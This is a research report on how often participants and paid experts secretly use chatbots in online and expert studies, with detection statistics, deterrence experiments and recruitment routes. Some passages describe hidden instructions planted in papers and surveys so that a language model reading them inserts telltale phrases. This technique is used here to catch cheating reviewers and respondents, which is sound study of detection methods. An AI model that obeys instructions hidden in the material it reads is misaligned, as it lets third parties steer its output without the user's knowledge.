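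A *per-protocol* analysis includes only people who followed the plan. In this trial, that meant the 64 people in each group who had used their assigned tools and either attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions or finished every task early. The choice of analysis affected the result for one task, growing human cells:

| Who is included | Succeeded with language models | Succeeded with the internet only | Difference | Probability of a lead this large by chance |
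|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, by assigned group | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 13.6 points | 5.9% |
| Only people who followed the plan | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 17.2 points | 2.5% |

Only the per-protocol difference is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent cut-off. But excluding people after random assignment may leave groups that are not comparable, even when similar numbers leave each group, as they did here (13 and 12).

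Excluding the four people who admitted using AI has the same weakness, because they may have been unusually keen or unusually stuck. The researchers can't also exclude the people in the other group who would have done the same, because they can't identify them.

### Correcting for imperfect compliance

Researchers can estimate the effect of *using* a language model without excluding any participants. Some participants would use one whichever group they were in, some would never use one, and the rest would use one only if given access. Random assignment puts about the same share of each type in both groups. People who always or never use a model behave the same way in either group, so the difference between the groups' results comes entirely from those who use one only if given access.

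Their share of the sample is the proportion who use a model in the group with access, minus the proportion who use one in the group without. So

effect of use = difference between assigned groups ÷ (share using a model with access − share using one without).

In Hong's trial, 75 of the 77 people with access to a model used one, as did 4 of the 76 without it. For growing cells, the corrected effect is 13.6 ÷ (0.974 − 0.053), or 14.7 points. If all seven people who didn't answer the survey had also used one, the effect would be 16.4 points.

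The correction increases the estimate and its margin of error in the same proportion, so the result is no more certain. The original range was −1.8 to 28.1 points, and the range for the first corrected estimate is about −2.0 to 30.5.

For the core sequence, the correction widens the language-model group's disadvantage from 1.4 to 1.5 points. Hidden assistance on the scale that participants admitted therefore can't explain why the trial found no benefit from language models. A likelier explanation is that the tasks were too hard for a benefit to show. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without language models and 40.4 percent with them. At the control group's actual success rate, they had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

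The correction assumes that assignment affects people's results only by changing whether they use a model. That assumption would fail if people in the control group gave up because they resented not having the better tools. The correction also assumes that no one does the opposite of what they are assigned, such as using a chatbot only because it is banned, and that one person's assignment doesn't affect another's result. Separate workspaces help with the last assumption by making it harder for participants to pass on a model's advice.

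The correction also works only if using a model means the same thing in both groups. The four people in Hong's control group used AI only occasionally, so counting them as full users probably makes the correction too large. In the debate example, dividing the measured 15.5 points by 0.85 gives 18.2 points, short of the true 20, because the hidden chatbot was better than the official help.

Researchers running online studies usually don't know how many participants cheated, but they can still report a range for the true benefit. Suppose a study measures a benefit of 17 points, and everyone in the assisted group uses the official help. If between 1 and 30 percent of the unaided group secretly used equally good help, the true benefit is between 17.2 and 24.3 points, before allowing for chance.

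## How can hidden language-model use be detected and deterred?

If researchers knew how many of their judges had secretly used a chatbot, they could replace that wide range with a much narrower one. No available method gives a reliable count, because each records behavior that tends to accompany language-model use, such as pasting text, and honest judges sometimes do the same things.

In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin tried most of the methods on the same 250 Americans, all with approval ratings above 98 percent. The participants answered a survey about drones and privacy with multiple-choice and open-ended questions. The survey page recorded typing, copying, pasting, mouse clicks and switches to other windows. The researchers wanted to find everyone who used a model to help write at least one open-ended answer.

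| Version of the survey | People | Flagged as language-model users |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific, 5 minutes | 50 | 8% |
| Prolific, 10 minutes | 50 | 2% |
| Prolific, 5 minutes, asked not to use AI | 50 | 0% |
| Mechanical Turk, 5 minutes | 49 | 83.7% |
| Mechanical Turk, 5 minutes, pasting disabled | 51 | At least 27.5%, judged by hand |

The gap between the platforms is far too large to be due to chance, but the individual figures are rough. The 8 percent is 4 people out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 19 percent. Xu and Malkin also never learned for certain who had used a model. They had tried to get confirmed cases in a pilot study by randomly assigning 88 students to use a language model or not, but the students behaved differently from people online. Some submitted answers several paragraphs long, which would be easy to spot without a detector.

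### What the text gives away

Some text classifiers, like the one Veselovsky's team trained, learn from labelled examples. Others measure how predictable each word is, because language models tend to produce likely words.

In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) tested six detectors on answers to three real surveys from before 2020, when answers could be trusted to be human. They added answers written by AI in three ways and scored each detector by how often it ranked a random AI response as more suspicious than a random human one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

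The best detector for each survey scored between 0.81 and 0.93 on answers a model had written from scratch, but only between 0.64 and 0.74 on answers a person had written and a model had polished. The best existing detectors averaged 0.61 when an AI agent filled in the whole survey in the style of a particular person. One detector did worse than chance on two of the surveys, probably because its training texts were nothing like short survey answers.

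Detectors' weakness on polished answers matters less in a study of judgment than in a study of writing, because the judgment may still be the participant's own. However, it means that a flagged answer could contain either the participant's opinion reworded by a chatbot or an opinion the chatbot generated.

According to *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence*, answers to open questions are often too short for automatic detection to work. Asking for longer answers would burden honest participants more than those using a chatbot. *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (2025), which describes two surveys on Prolific, used a commercial detector only to support the researchers' own reading of the answers, because its scores are only probabilities.

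Wang and colleagues detected agents better by looking at all of each respondent's answers together. In a survey on mental health, for example, agents typically answered 10 open-ended questions, while people answered 2. The agents' answers also varied less in length. Combining four such signs raised the average score from 0.61 to 0.75. Yet if researchers accept wrongly flagging 5 percent of people, this method still catches only 27.7 percent of the agents, compared with 12.0 percent for the best existing detectors.

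People aren't reliable detectors either. In *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence*, students who knew some computer science were correct about 76 percent of the time. Xu and Malkin's two raters agreed on most answers, and 80 percent of the participants they suspected had also triggered the automatic rules. But the rules had missed the other 6, and the raters passed 11 people whom the rules had flagged.

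None of this helps with fixed-format answers, such as a choice between A and B, which appeared in about half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found.

### What copying, typing and switching windows show

Copying and pasting is the most obvious trace of chatbot use, but a single instance is weak evidence. In Xu and Malkin's data, 30.7 percent of participants copied or pasted something at least once. They therefore flagged participants who had either both copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted at least ten words from somewhere else, or pasted at least once for every open-ended question. These rules can still flag honest participants who write their answers in another program, so it makes sense to ask participants to write on the survey page.

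How strongly pasting suggests AI use depends on the task. In the first study in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 161 Prolific workers summarised medical abstracts, and 53 percent of them copied and pasted. A text classifier labelled 55 percent of those workers' summaries as AI-written, compared with 9 percent of the rest. Pasting was clearly related to AI use, but excluding everyone who pasted would have discarded many summaries that looked human-written.

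Keystroke records can also show whether a person could have typed the answer. Asher and colleagues analysed three Prolific studies with 928 participants between May and July 2025. Their tool flagged people who pasted text or pressed far too few keys for the length of their answer, and the researchers then compared each flagged person's keystrokes with the final text by hand. About 9 percent of participants apparently hadn't typed the answers they submitted, even though the studies had tried to deter this. These participants were more than twice as likely as others to share a location with another participant, and they answered questionnaires less consistently.

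The preprint of *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* called these answers "AI-assisted". The published version describes them only as consistent with AI assistance or other kinds of outsourcing. The second description is better because keystroke records can show that a participant didn't type an answer on the page, but not who wrote it. Someone who dictates an answer could leave much the same record as someone who pastes one from ChatGPT.

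Typing is still the most promising of these signals for detecting agents. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, commercial agents with only general instructions failed the typing test every time, and no one tested in person failed it. The test allowed for the patterns that autocomplete produces, which reduces false alarms.

A full typing log can contain sensitive words that a person deleted before submitting. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* recommends storing only patterns, such as whether someone typed or pasted. Xu and Malkin did record what participants typed and said so in the consent form. Disclosing this was right, though the warning may have discouraged some people from using AI.

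Window switches are easier to record but are weaker evidence of language-model use. A tool called TaskMaster measures how long participants spend away from a survey window, which APS Observer, the magazine of the Association for Psychological Science, describes as a proxy for inattention. Time away can't distinguish a person who consulted a chatbot from one who read an email. Xu and Malkin found that counting window switches classified 79.9 percent of participants correctly, taking their other rules as the truth. This is only slightly better than flagging no one, which would have been right 76.9 percent of the time, since the other rules had flagged 46 of the 199 people in this analysis.

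Completion time is no more useful for detecting AI use. Xu and Malkin's flagged participants took longer, with a median of about 607 seconds compared with 372. This runs against the usual assumption that cheats finish early, though the difference was not statistically significant. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, people who admitted using a model took 22 percent less time. A minimum time therefore catches people who rush but does little to identify those who used AI.

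### Asking questions that reveal AI use

The easiest method is to ask participants at the end whether they used AI, and to promise that the answer won't affect their pay. When Xu and Malkin did this, all 150 of their Prolific participants said no, including the five whom the other rules had flagged. In the basic version on Mechanical Turk, 38.8 percent said yes.

Asking workers whether they used AI is worthwhile because some answer honestly, but the share who say yes is a poor estimate of the share who used it. In the Prolific experiment in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, two strict rules identified 31 workers who had almost certainly used ChatGPT, and only 11 of them admitted it. Another 31 workers admitted using ChatGPT although neither the rules nor the text classifier had flagged them.

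People and language models tend to answer some questions differently. Xu and Malkin asked participants whom they would like to have dinner with. Of the 46 flagged participants, 16 named a scientist, such as Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with one of the 153 others. The others more often named a friend or relative. When asked for the shape of a red ball, 80.4 percent of the flagged participants said something like "sphere", whereas 68.6 percent of the others said "round" or "circle". Such answers can justify a closer look at a participant, but they don't prove model use, because people also give them without a model's help.

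Differences between flagged and unflagged participants in this study could also be differences between platforms. The published percentages imply that 41 of the 46 flagged people came from Mechanical Turk, while 145 of the 153 others came from Prolific. Surprisingly, only 67.4 percent of flagged participants passed a comprehension question, compared with 90.9 percent of the others. Current chatbots answered the question correctly, so Xu and Malkin suggest that these people used a model for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest. But Mechanical Turk was already known for careless clicking before ChatGPT existed, so the platform could also explain the gap.

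In a debate experiment, researchers can ask judges about specific material from the debate, such as which quotation did most to change their minds. An answer that only summarises the whole debate is a reason to suspect language-model use. Prolific's standard advice to ask about personal experience is less useful here, because the debate is about a story the judges weren't allowed to read.

### Why a good detector can be mostly wrong

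*Sensitivity* is the share of language-model users whom a detector flags, and *specificity* is the share of non-users whom it does not flag. A detector with 90 percent sensitivity and 98 percent specificity would be excellent by the standards above. If it were used on 10,000 participants, the share of flagged participants who had actually used a language model would depend on how common such use was in the group.

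| True rate of AI use | Users flagged | Honest people flagged | Share of flagged people who used AI | AI use left after excluding everyone flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 of 100 | 198 of 9,900 | 31% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 900 of 1,000 | 180 of 9,000 | 83% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 2,700 of 3,000 | 140 of 7,000 | 95% | 4.2% |

If 1 percent of participants use AI, more than two-thirds of the people the detector flags are innocent, because there are so many honest participants that even the small share wrongly flagged outnumbers the cheats it catches. If 30 percent use AI, a flag from the same detector is strong evidence, but the detector also misses far more AI use.

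Less accurate methods are almost useless when AI use is rare. If 1 percent of participants used AI, and raters correctly identified 76 percent of human answers and 76 percent of AI answers, only 3 percent of the people they suspected would have used it.

A detector can still measure how common AI use is, even when it can't say who is responsible. If it flags a share f of participants, the true rate is approximately

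(f − share of honest people flagged) ÷ (sensitivity − share of honest people flagged).

If the detector in the table flags 5 percent of a sample, the corrected estimate is (0.05 − 0.02) ÷ (0.90 − 0.02), or 3.4 percent. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* used a similar correction, which raised the estimate for its first study only from 33.3 to 35.4 percent. The correction matters much more when the flagged share is close to the false-alarm rate, where a small error in that rate can greatly change the estimate.

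Combining tests isn't enough to detect hidden language-model use reliably. Zhang's five tests together flagged more online participants as suspicious than the typing test alone, but they raised the false-alarm rate from 0 to 2.4 percent. Flagging only people who fail at least two tests would reduce false alarms but miss more language-model users.

### What Prolific's checks cover

Prolific offers two optional, automatic authenticity checks. According to Prolific's *What are authenticity checks?*, the LLM check looks for behaviour like pasting and switching windows on free-text questions, and the bot check looks across the whole study for signs that a program is answering. Both work with Qualtrics, LimeSurvey, Pavlovia and Prolific's own task software. Putting only one free-text question on each page lets the LLM check link behaviour to a particular answer.

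Neither check is likely to catch a judge who reads a debate, asks ChatGPT which side is right and selects that answer. The LLM check applies only to free text, and the bot check shouldn't flag the judge because a real person is clicking. This is probably the kind of cheating that would most harm a debate experiment.

Prolific's published accuracy figures also need careful interpretation, because precision, the share of flagged answers that really were AI-assisted, depends on how common AI-assisted answers are. *Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) reports that the LLM check had 98.7 percent precision and wrongly flagged 0.6 percent of genuine answers. Both figures can be true only if at least 31 percent of the answers in the test were AI-assisted. In a study with the same false-alarm rate but only 1 percent AI-assisted answers, precision would be at most 63 percent, even if the check caught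 every one of them.

Gordon also reports how other methods performed in the bot check's pilot test, which used about 125 people with the highest approval ratings and the same number of surveys completed by AI agents.

| Method | Agents caught | People correctly passed |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific's bot check | 100% | 100% |
| Visual illusions that confuse AI systems | 100% | 71% |
| Qualtrics' reCAPTCHA score | 96% | 93% |
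| Mouse movements | 94% | 96% |
| Questions that people shouldn't be able to answer | 47% | 69% |
| Ordinary attention checks | 32% | 86% |
| Pairs of questions that test consistency | 30% | 85% |

A perfect result with 125 people does not rule out a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, because a detector with that rate would still have about an 8 percent chance of flagging none of them. On a platform where agents produce 1 percent of submissions or fewer, false alarms at that rate would outnumber the agents.

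Zhang and colleagues got better results with some of the same ideas. Their five best tests included a reCAPTCHA score, a multipart version of the questions people shouldn't be able to answer, and hidden instructions that only a program would read. Prolific's *How do I prevent AI-generated responses in my study?* lists hidden instructions among the techniques that don't work, but it cites a 2020 article, from before people had chatbots that follow written instructions. Prolific also objects, more persuasively, that hidden text may become visible to people who use dark mode or a screen reader. Rilla and colleagues hid an instruction to mention hazelnuts, and 16 participants mentioned them. Only two of the 16 had a suspicious reCAPTCHA score, so the two tests mostly flagged different people.

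All the accuracy figures for Prolific's checks come from the company or from research it paid for. Zhang's team found few suspicious participants on Prolific, which is independent evidence about its participant pool but not about its detector. Prolific says it can't publish every check and threshold because that would help people beat them. This concern is reasonable, but as Westwood objected, withholding the details means researchers have to trust a company's claims about its own product.

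The company's guarantee pays out only when the bot check rates a submission as "low authenticity". A "mixed" rating or a researcher's own evidence doesn't count. Researchers based in Italy, Spain or Brazil aren't eligible.

Experiments in which participants question a model may not qualify for Prolific's guarantee. Prolific tells researchers not to use the bot check when a study requires AI tools, including language models, but the guarantee's terms allow studies to ask participants to use AI for support. Researchers planning an experiment like Recchia's would need to ask Prolific which rule applies. Debate studies that use finished transcripts avoid this problem because participants don't interact with a model.

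### Do requests and obstacles reduce AI use?

The best experiment on deterrence is the second study in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (July 2023). Veselovsky and colleagues randomly assigned 720 Prolific workers to nine versions of the summarising task, which combined three sets of instructions with three copying conditions. The instructions either made no request about AI, indirectly asked workers to use their own words, or directly asked them not to use ChatGPT or other AI models and warned that the researchers would be monitoring. Workers could either copy the abstract normally, see it only as an image, or work with copying and pasting disabled. The table gives the text classifier's estimates of how many used a model.

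| | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request combined with either obstacle, the image or disabled pasting, cut AI use by a little over 40 percent. Averaged across the table, the direct request lowered AI use by about 6 percentage points, the image by 8 and disabled pasting by 7, all statistically significant effects. The indirect request lowered it by about 2 points, which could easily be chance.

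The direct request looked much more effective in self-reports than in the classifier's estimates. With no obstacles in place, it reduced the share of workers who admitted using AI from 15.8 to 3.0 percent, while the classifier's estimate of use fell only from 27.6 to 24.0 percent. The request probably made people less willing to admit using AI. Researchers who ask participants not to use AI can therefore expect less honest answers when they later ask whether participants used it.

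Prolific cites the same experiment as evidence that explicit instructions reduce AI use, from 10.9 to 7.1 percent. Those figures come from the groups given the two strict rules, each with about 80 workers, so a difference that small could be due to chance. The pattern across all nine groups is better evidence that direct requests help.

Xu and Malkin asked Prolific participants to agree to complete the survey without AI, and the number flagged for AI use fell from 4 of 50 to none. This result is encouraging but inconclusive. An 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 8 to 4 percent would have required about 550 people in each group. The page asking for the agreement also combined a request, a reason and a pledge, so the effect of the pledge alone is unknown.

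Requests seem to work better on AI agents. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin had three commercial agents attempt the survey. The agents completed it in 38 of 90 attempts without the request and 7 of 90 with it. In all seven, the agent chose the option saying that it couldn't guarantee not to use AI. Agents that finished any version of the survey nearly always said they were AI when asked. Commercial agents may change, and people may use other kinds, but a request takes so little effort that there is no good reason to leave it out.

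Making AI harder to use can backfire. When Xu and Malkin disabled pasting on Mechanical Turk, 29.4 percent of participants gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. The estimated rate of AI use was much lower than in the basic version, but the researchers had to judge it by hand because their main rules relied on pasting. Some people who would have pasted an answer seem to have typed a word or two instead, though such answers are easy to recognise. Xu and Malkin expect disabling pasting to work better on other platforms, but they still recommend allowing pasting.

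One reason to allow pasting is that it gives researchers their best evidence of AI use. Blocking it may reduce AI use but leave researchers unable to detect what remains. As a partial compromise, Rilla's team blocked pasting but recorded every attempt.

The image obstacle has aged worse, because chatbots in common use can now read images. It also creates difficulties for people with poor eyesight.

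### What stronger measures cost

| Measure | Cost | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | Almost nothing | A modest reduction among people, and a larger one among commercial agents |
| Pledge | Almost nothing | Unknown, because Xu and Malkin tested it only with a request |
| Closed-format answers | The loss of participants' reasons | Little, and they remove the text that detectors need |
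| Images or disabled pasting | Little money, but less convenience and less evidence | A modest reduction in 2023 |
| Live video | Staff time and privacy | Probably large, but unmeasured in these experiments |
| Supervised room | Staff, space, equipment and travel | Large but incomplete |
| Vetting of workers by the platform | Part of the platform's fee | Removes false identities and some repeat offenders |

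Live video is expensive mainly because someone has to watch. Suppose, using invented rates, that 200 judges each take part for an hour at £12, for a total of £2,400, and a supervisor costs £20 an hour. Watching the judges one at a time adds £4,000, while watching them in groups of five adds £800. Rilla and colleagues mention sessions in which people answer aloud, and warn about the privacy of recordings. Speaking to a researcher might also make judges more careful, so every experimental condition should have the same supervision.

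Researchers can control the devices in a supervised room such as Hong's laboratory, but a few people in the control group there still admitted occasional AI use. Xu and Malkin suggest that platforms could offer a middle option, such as the locked browsers universities use for exams at home. They consider screen recording a last resort.

Vetting mainly checks who is using an account. Prolific sometimes requires participants to take a new live video selfie within an hour, compares it with their identity document and suspends anyone who fails. This makes it harder to sell an account or hand it to a program, but it doesn't stop a verified participant from using ChatGPT in another window.

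Platforms could also act on a worker's record across many studies, which no single researcher can see. This could be effective, since a small minority of the workers in Sehgal's data made most of the assisted submissions. Prolific warns participants when it flags them, and repeated flags can lead to a temporary restriction. But an honest worker with 1,750 submissions, the average in Sehgal's sample, would get about ten false flags if every study used a check that wrongly flagged 0.6 percent of honest submissions. A platform should therefore consider the share of a worker's submissions that are flagged, not just the number of flags.

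In a typical online debate experiment, researchers could easily ask participants not to use AI, record their keystrokes as they answer a written question, and ask at the end whether they used AI. If hidden help in the unaided group could reverse the conclusion, the researchers could also supervise some of that group. Much higher scores among the unsupervised judges would suggest that some of them had help.

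### What to do about a flagged participant

Researchers should normally pay participants even when their own tests flag them for AI use. Xu and Malkin paid everyone, including the Mechanical Turk workers they suspected. If 1 percent of participants used AI, the detector described earlier would flag about six people in a study of 200, about four of them wrongly. Paying all six £12 each would cost only £72, and no innocent participant would lose pay.

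Under Prolific's rules, researchers can use its advice on preventing AI-generated answers when deciding whether to exclude someone from the analysis, but they can't refuse payment based on their own detection methods. They may refuse payment based on a low score on one of Prolific's authenticity checks. However, Prolific tells participants that a flag is something for the researcher to review, not a decision, and participants can dispute a rejection. Before rejecting someone, a researcher should read the answers and check that nothing in the study invited outside help.

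Excluding people from the analysis is a separate decision, and it needs a rule fixed in advance, as attention checks do. Xu and Malkin's ten-word rule for copying and pasting would be usable, but "looked AI-written" is too subjective, because the person applying it may know which answers support the hypothesis.

Even a fixed rule can bias the comparison by excluding honest people. In a hypothetical example, two groups of 100 judges each average 65 percent accuracy, and nobody cheats. In the group that reads long debates, the ten most careful judges, who are right 90 percent of the time, copy passages into a separate file to make notes, then paste their explanations back. If the rule excludes those ten, the rest of their group averages 62.2 percent, and debate appears to reduce accuracy. Researchers can avoid this bias by excluding people only for what they do on a written practice question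 before random assignment, but they will then miss anyone who first uses a chatbot during the debate.

Papers should therefore report results with and without the flagged participants, so that readers can see how much depends on the detector.

Researchers can also use the flags to correct the result without excluding anyone. Suppose the earlier detector flags 5 percent of the unaided group, which implies that about 3.4 percent used AI, and the measured benefit of the official help is 17 points. If the hidden help was as good as the official help and the other group didn't cheat, the true benefit is about 17.6 points. This estimate is much more informative than a range up to 24.3 points, but its accuracy depends on knowing the detector's error rates, which researchers should measure on supervised people who answer the same questions.

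## How are experts recruited, and do they work unaided?

Experts can use a chatbot as easily as crowdworkers can, so hiring them doesn't solve the problem of hidden assistance. Researchers who hire experts must also check whether their recruits have the knowledge they claim.

### Where researchers find experts

Researchers can approach experts directly through universities, employers and professional communities. They know a good deal about the people they hire this way, but they have to find and persuade them one at a time. Rates vary widely. Professional canvassers in Hackenburg's study earned £140 an hour. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, paid experienced open-source programmers $150 an hour in one study and $50 in the next.

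Researchers can advertise a job on freelance sites such as Upwork and choose among the applicants. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) used Upwork to hire biologists for tasks that combined molecular biology with programming, such as writing instructions for a laboratory robot. They required a relevant PhD or equivalent industry experience, at least one year of molecular biology and two years of Python programming, and they checked applicants' CVs. They paid $200 per task with a five-hour limit, so someone who used all the time earned $40 an hour.

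Expert-annotation companies recruit specialists mainly to train and test commercial AI systems. *Is Mercor the Future of the (White Collar) Gig Economy?* (gadallon) reports that one such company, Mercor, pays up to $200 an hour. Mercor told Fortune (2026) that it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, 80 percent of them in the United States. Contractors set their own hours, and projects last weeks or months, which would suit a long oversight experiment. Outlier, a competitor owned by Scale AI, claims to have over 900,000 "verified experts" and to have paid out more than $600 million. That averages about $670 per expert, so many have probably done very little work there.

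Some research panels let researchers filter for experts. Prolific claimed to have over 1,500 verified experts in *Introducing Domain Experts* (Zauhy, 2025) and promised data "in hours, not months". It recommended paying at least $30 an hour for language specialists, $50 for scientists and programmers, and $100 for health professionals and senior experts. Prolific says in a job advertisement for clinicians that researchers tend to pay $130 an hour. It now claims more than 20,000 verified health professionals alone in *The right expertise, when your project needs it*, though it may not define "verified" the same way in both counts.

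| Route | Pay per hour | Credential checks | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contact | $50 to $150 in METR's two studies | The researchers' own knowledge and enquiries | Usually slow |
| Freelance site | About $40 in *ABC-Bench* | CVs checked by the researchers | Depends on the applicants |
| Annotation company | Up to $200 at Mercor | Mostly done by the company | Suited to projects of weeks or months |
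| Expert filter on a panel | $30 to $130 | Tests, documents and official registers, according to the company | Hours, according to the company |

The pay in the table excludes any fee that the platform or company charges.

### What credentials can and can't show

Prolific says it checks doctors' credentials against official registers, such as the one kept by Britain's General Medical Council. Prolific's *Domain Experts* describes further checks on work history, publications and academic citations, as well as skills tests that admit only the top scorers. These are the company's claims, and outsiders can't easily tell how strict the checks are.

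Even a genuine credential doesn't show that its holder is doing the work. Reporters for AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* posed as people with European accounts to trade and found a black market on Facebook and WhatsApp. Posts offered verified accounts on Outlier, Prolific and similar platforms. Some account owners hired a person in a poorer country to do the work and split the pay. One man said his team could handle maths, physics and chemistry accounts, but that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

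The investigation can't show how common this is, and some of the offers were scams. A reporter paid $100 for an Outlier account and never received it. Outlier said it requires every contributor to pass identity verification and investigates suspicious accounts. A short video call before the study, with a few questions about the participant's field, would make it harder for an impostor to take part.

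Researchers also have to decide what they mean by "expert". They can require a degree, some years of practice or a passing score on a test, and these requirements can select quite different people. Liu and colleagues point out that there is no consensus on the right definition. In some fields, there is no formal qualification for the relevant experience. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025) found that people who often use language models for writing were highly accurate at recognising AI-written text, without any training.

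The *ABC-Bench* biologists were well qualified but averaged 0.20 out of 1 on the robot task, while every AI system scored at least 0.51. The biologists' scores varied considerably, and several made programming mistakes despite having two years of Python experience. They might have been excellent biologists who rarely wrote this kind of program.

A short test on the actual task would have shown this in advance. In an invented example, 40 applicants have the right degree, but only 20 can do the task well. Those 20 get 80 percent of short practice questions right, and the others get 30 percent. If passing requires at least four right answers out of five, about 15 of the capable applicants pass and fewer than one of the others does. About 96 percent of those who pass can do the task well, compared with half of all applicants. Paying all 40 applicants $50 an hour for a 15-minute test would cost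 $500.

The practice questions should be different from the ones in the study, and someone should supervise the test, since applicants might be able to pass it with a chatbot. Screening also changes what the result means. If the claim is that a model outperforms typical biology PhDs, removing those who can't program makes the baseline too high. But if the experts are writing an answer key, they don't need to be typical, and the test is well worth running.

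### Who agrees to take part

Expert work on AI attracts people who have time for it. Futurism describes a car journalist who lost his job in 2024 and now critiques AI-written news articles for Mercor. He may be as skilled as journalists who still have jobs, but a panel of unemployed experts could differ from working professionals in how recently they have practised or how much they need the money.

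Experts also have strong opinions about AI. The physics publisher IOP Publishing asked researchers how they would feel if reviewers used AI to write reports on their papers, and 195 of 345 (57 percent) said they would be unhappy. An expert who dislikes AI might judge a model's answers harshly, while one who earns a living training models might be more generous. Random assignment balances such opinions between groups, but a result such as "experts trusted the model 60 percent of the time" still depends on which experts agreed to take part. Researchers can ask about these opinions before the study and, where possible, hide which answers came from AI.

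The easiest experts to recruit are the researchers themselves. They are useful for finding faults in a task, but they already know the answers to questions they wrote. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tests how well AI systems plan machine-learning experiments and interpret the results, therefore used different people to check the tasks and to set the baseline. During development, a person tried to cheat on each task and then solve it properly. For the baseline, the study recruited 24 other researchers who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. It paid each of them to read about the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before starting, so that rusty knowledge wouldn't lower their scores.

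### Do experts use AI when told not to?

Some experts work unaided. The best evidence comes from peer review, in which researchers assess each other's papers before publication. ICML, a large machine-learning conference, had two policies for its 2026 reviewers. One banned language models, and the other allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. According to ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*, reviewers declared which policy they wanted to follow. Nobody who strongly preferred to use AI had to work under the ban.

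*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that conference organisers caught 506 reviewers who had used language models after agreeing not to. The organisers had hidden an instruction in each paper telling language models to include two phrases in the review. They chose the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was extremely unlikely to use both by accident. A person then checked every suspicious review. The organisers rejected 497 papers linked to the reviewers they caught.

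The 506 reviewers had used language models in 795 reviews, about 1 percent of all the reviews at the conference. The conference total includes reviews by people who were allowed to use AI, so the rate among those under the ban must be higher. If half of the reviews were under the ban, it would be about 2 percent. Many more violations probably escaped detection, because the method mainly catches people who give a model the whole paper and paste its answer into the review, and because reviewers could have read about the method online during most of the review period.

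Ten cancer journals also banned AI in peer review in late 2023. Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, ran a text detector on 29,544 sets of reviewers' comments. The number it flagged fell from 46 to 34 in the quarter when the ban began, then started rising again. Evanko and Di Natale describe this fall as more than 50 percent, but these counts give 26 percent. In 2024, the detector flagged 4.8 percent of comments. Few of these are likely to be false alarms, because it had flagged only 4 of 12,908 comments from before ChatGPT's release. But it couldn't distinguish a review that AI had written from one that AI had translated or edited, so some of the flagged reviewers may have formed their own opinions.

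Peer reviewers are experts, but they are usually unpaid and often short of time. Paid experts in an experiment may behave differently, and there is much less evidence about them. Futurism reports on internal documents from a Scale AI programme that was supposed to use experts to train Google's AI. According to the documents, contributors submitted large amounts of spam between March 2023 and April 2024, including reasoning written by GPT. The report gives no spam rate, and many of the spammers may not have been experts.

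Researchers who monitor their experts have found violations too. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) used data from professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, whose screens and voices were recorded as they worked. The researchers discarded some attempts because people had used forbidden AI tools. They kept 286 of about 460 attempts, but most of the others could have been excluded for ordinary reasons, such as failing the task, so these numbers don't show how often people used AI.

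Liu and colleagues relied on Upwork's screenshots and compared the biologists' answers with answers from AI models. These checks would probably catch a biologist who copied a whole solution, but not one who asked a chatbot for advice on a phone.

Other violations are accidental. In *ChatGPT* (2026), a study of ten programmers, one of the five who weren't allowed to use AI opened an AI summary at the top of a web search on two occasions. The researchers kept this person in the study because the summaries didn't seem to help. Hong's team avoided this by blocking such summaries.

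There seems to be no good estimate of how often recruited experts secretly use AI. The peer-review figures show that some experts use it even after promising not to. Whether experts cheat more or less often than crowdworkers is unclear from these figures, because the tasks, rewards and detection methods were so different.

### When experts refuse to work without AI

Some experts openly say they don't want to work without AI. In August 2025, METR began a second study of how AI affects programmers' speed, after an earlier trial in which AI slowed them down. The new study had 57 programmers, 10 of them from the earlier trial. They listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

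In February 2026, METR announced that it would change the design because the results had become unreliable. More programmers were declining to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI.

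These refusals bias the result because people who expect the most from AI are the most likely to refuse. Suppose AI reduces working time by 10 percent for 60 programmers and by 50 percent for another 40, an average of 26 percent. If 30 of the 40 refuse to take part, the average among the remaining 70 is only 16 percent. Random assignment can't fix this because the refusals happen before it. The estimate falls further if the remaining programmers withhold the tasks on which AI would help them most.

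METR estimated that AI reduced working time by 18 percent for the returning programmers and by 4 percent for the new ones, but both results could easily be due to chance. METR believes the true benefit was probably larger. The lower pay probably contributed to the refusals too. Nobody knows how many of those who refused would have accepted the old rate.

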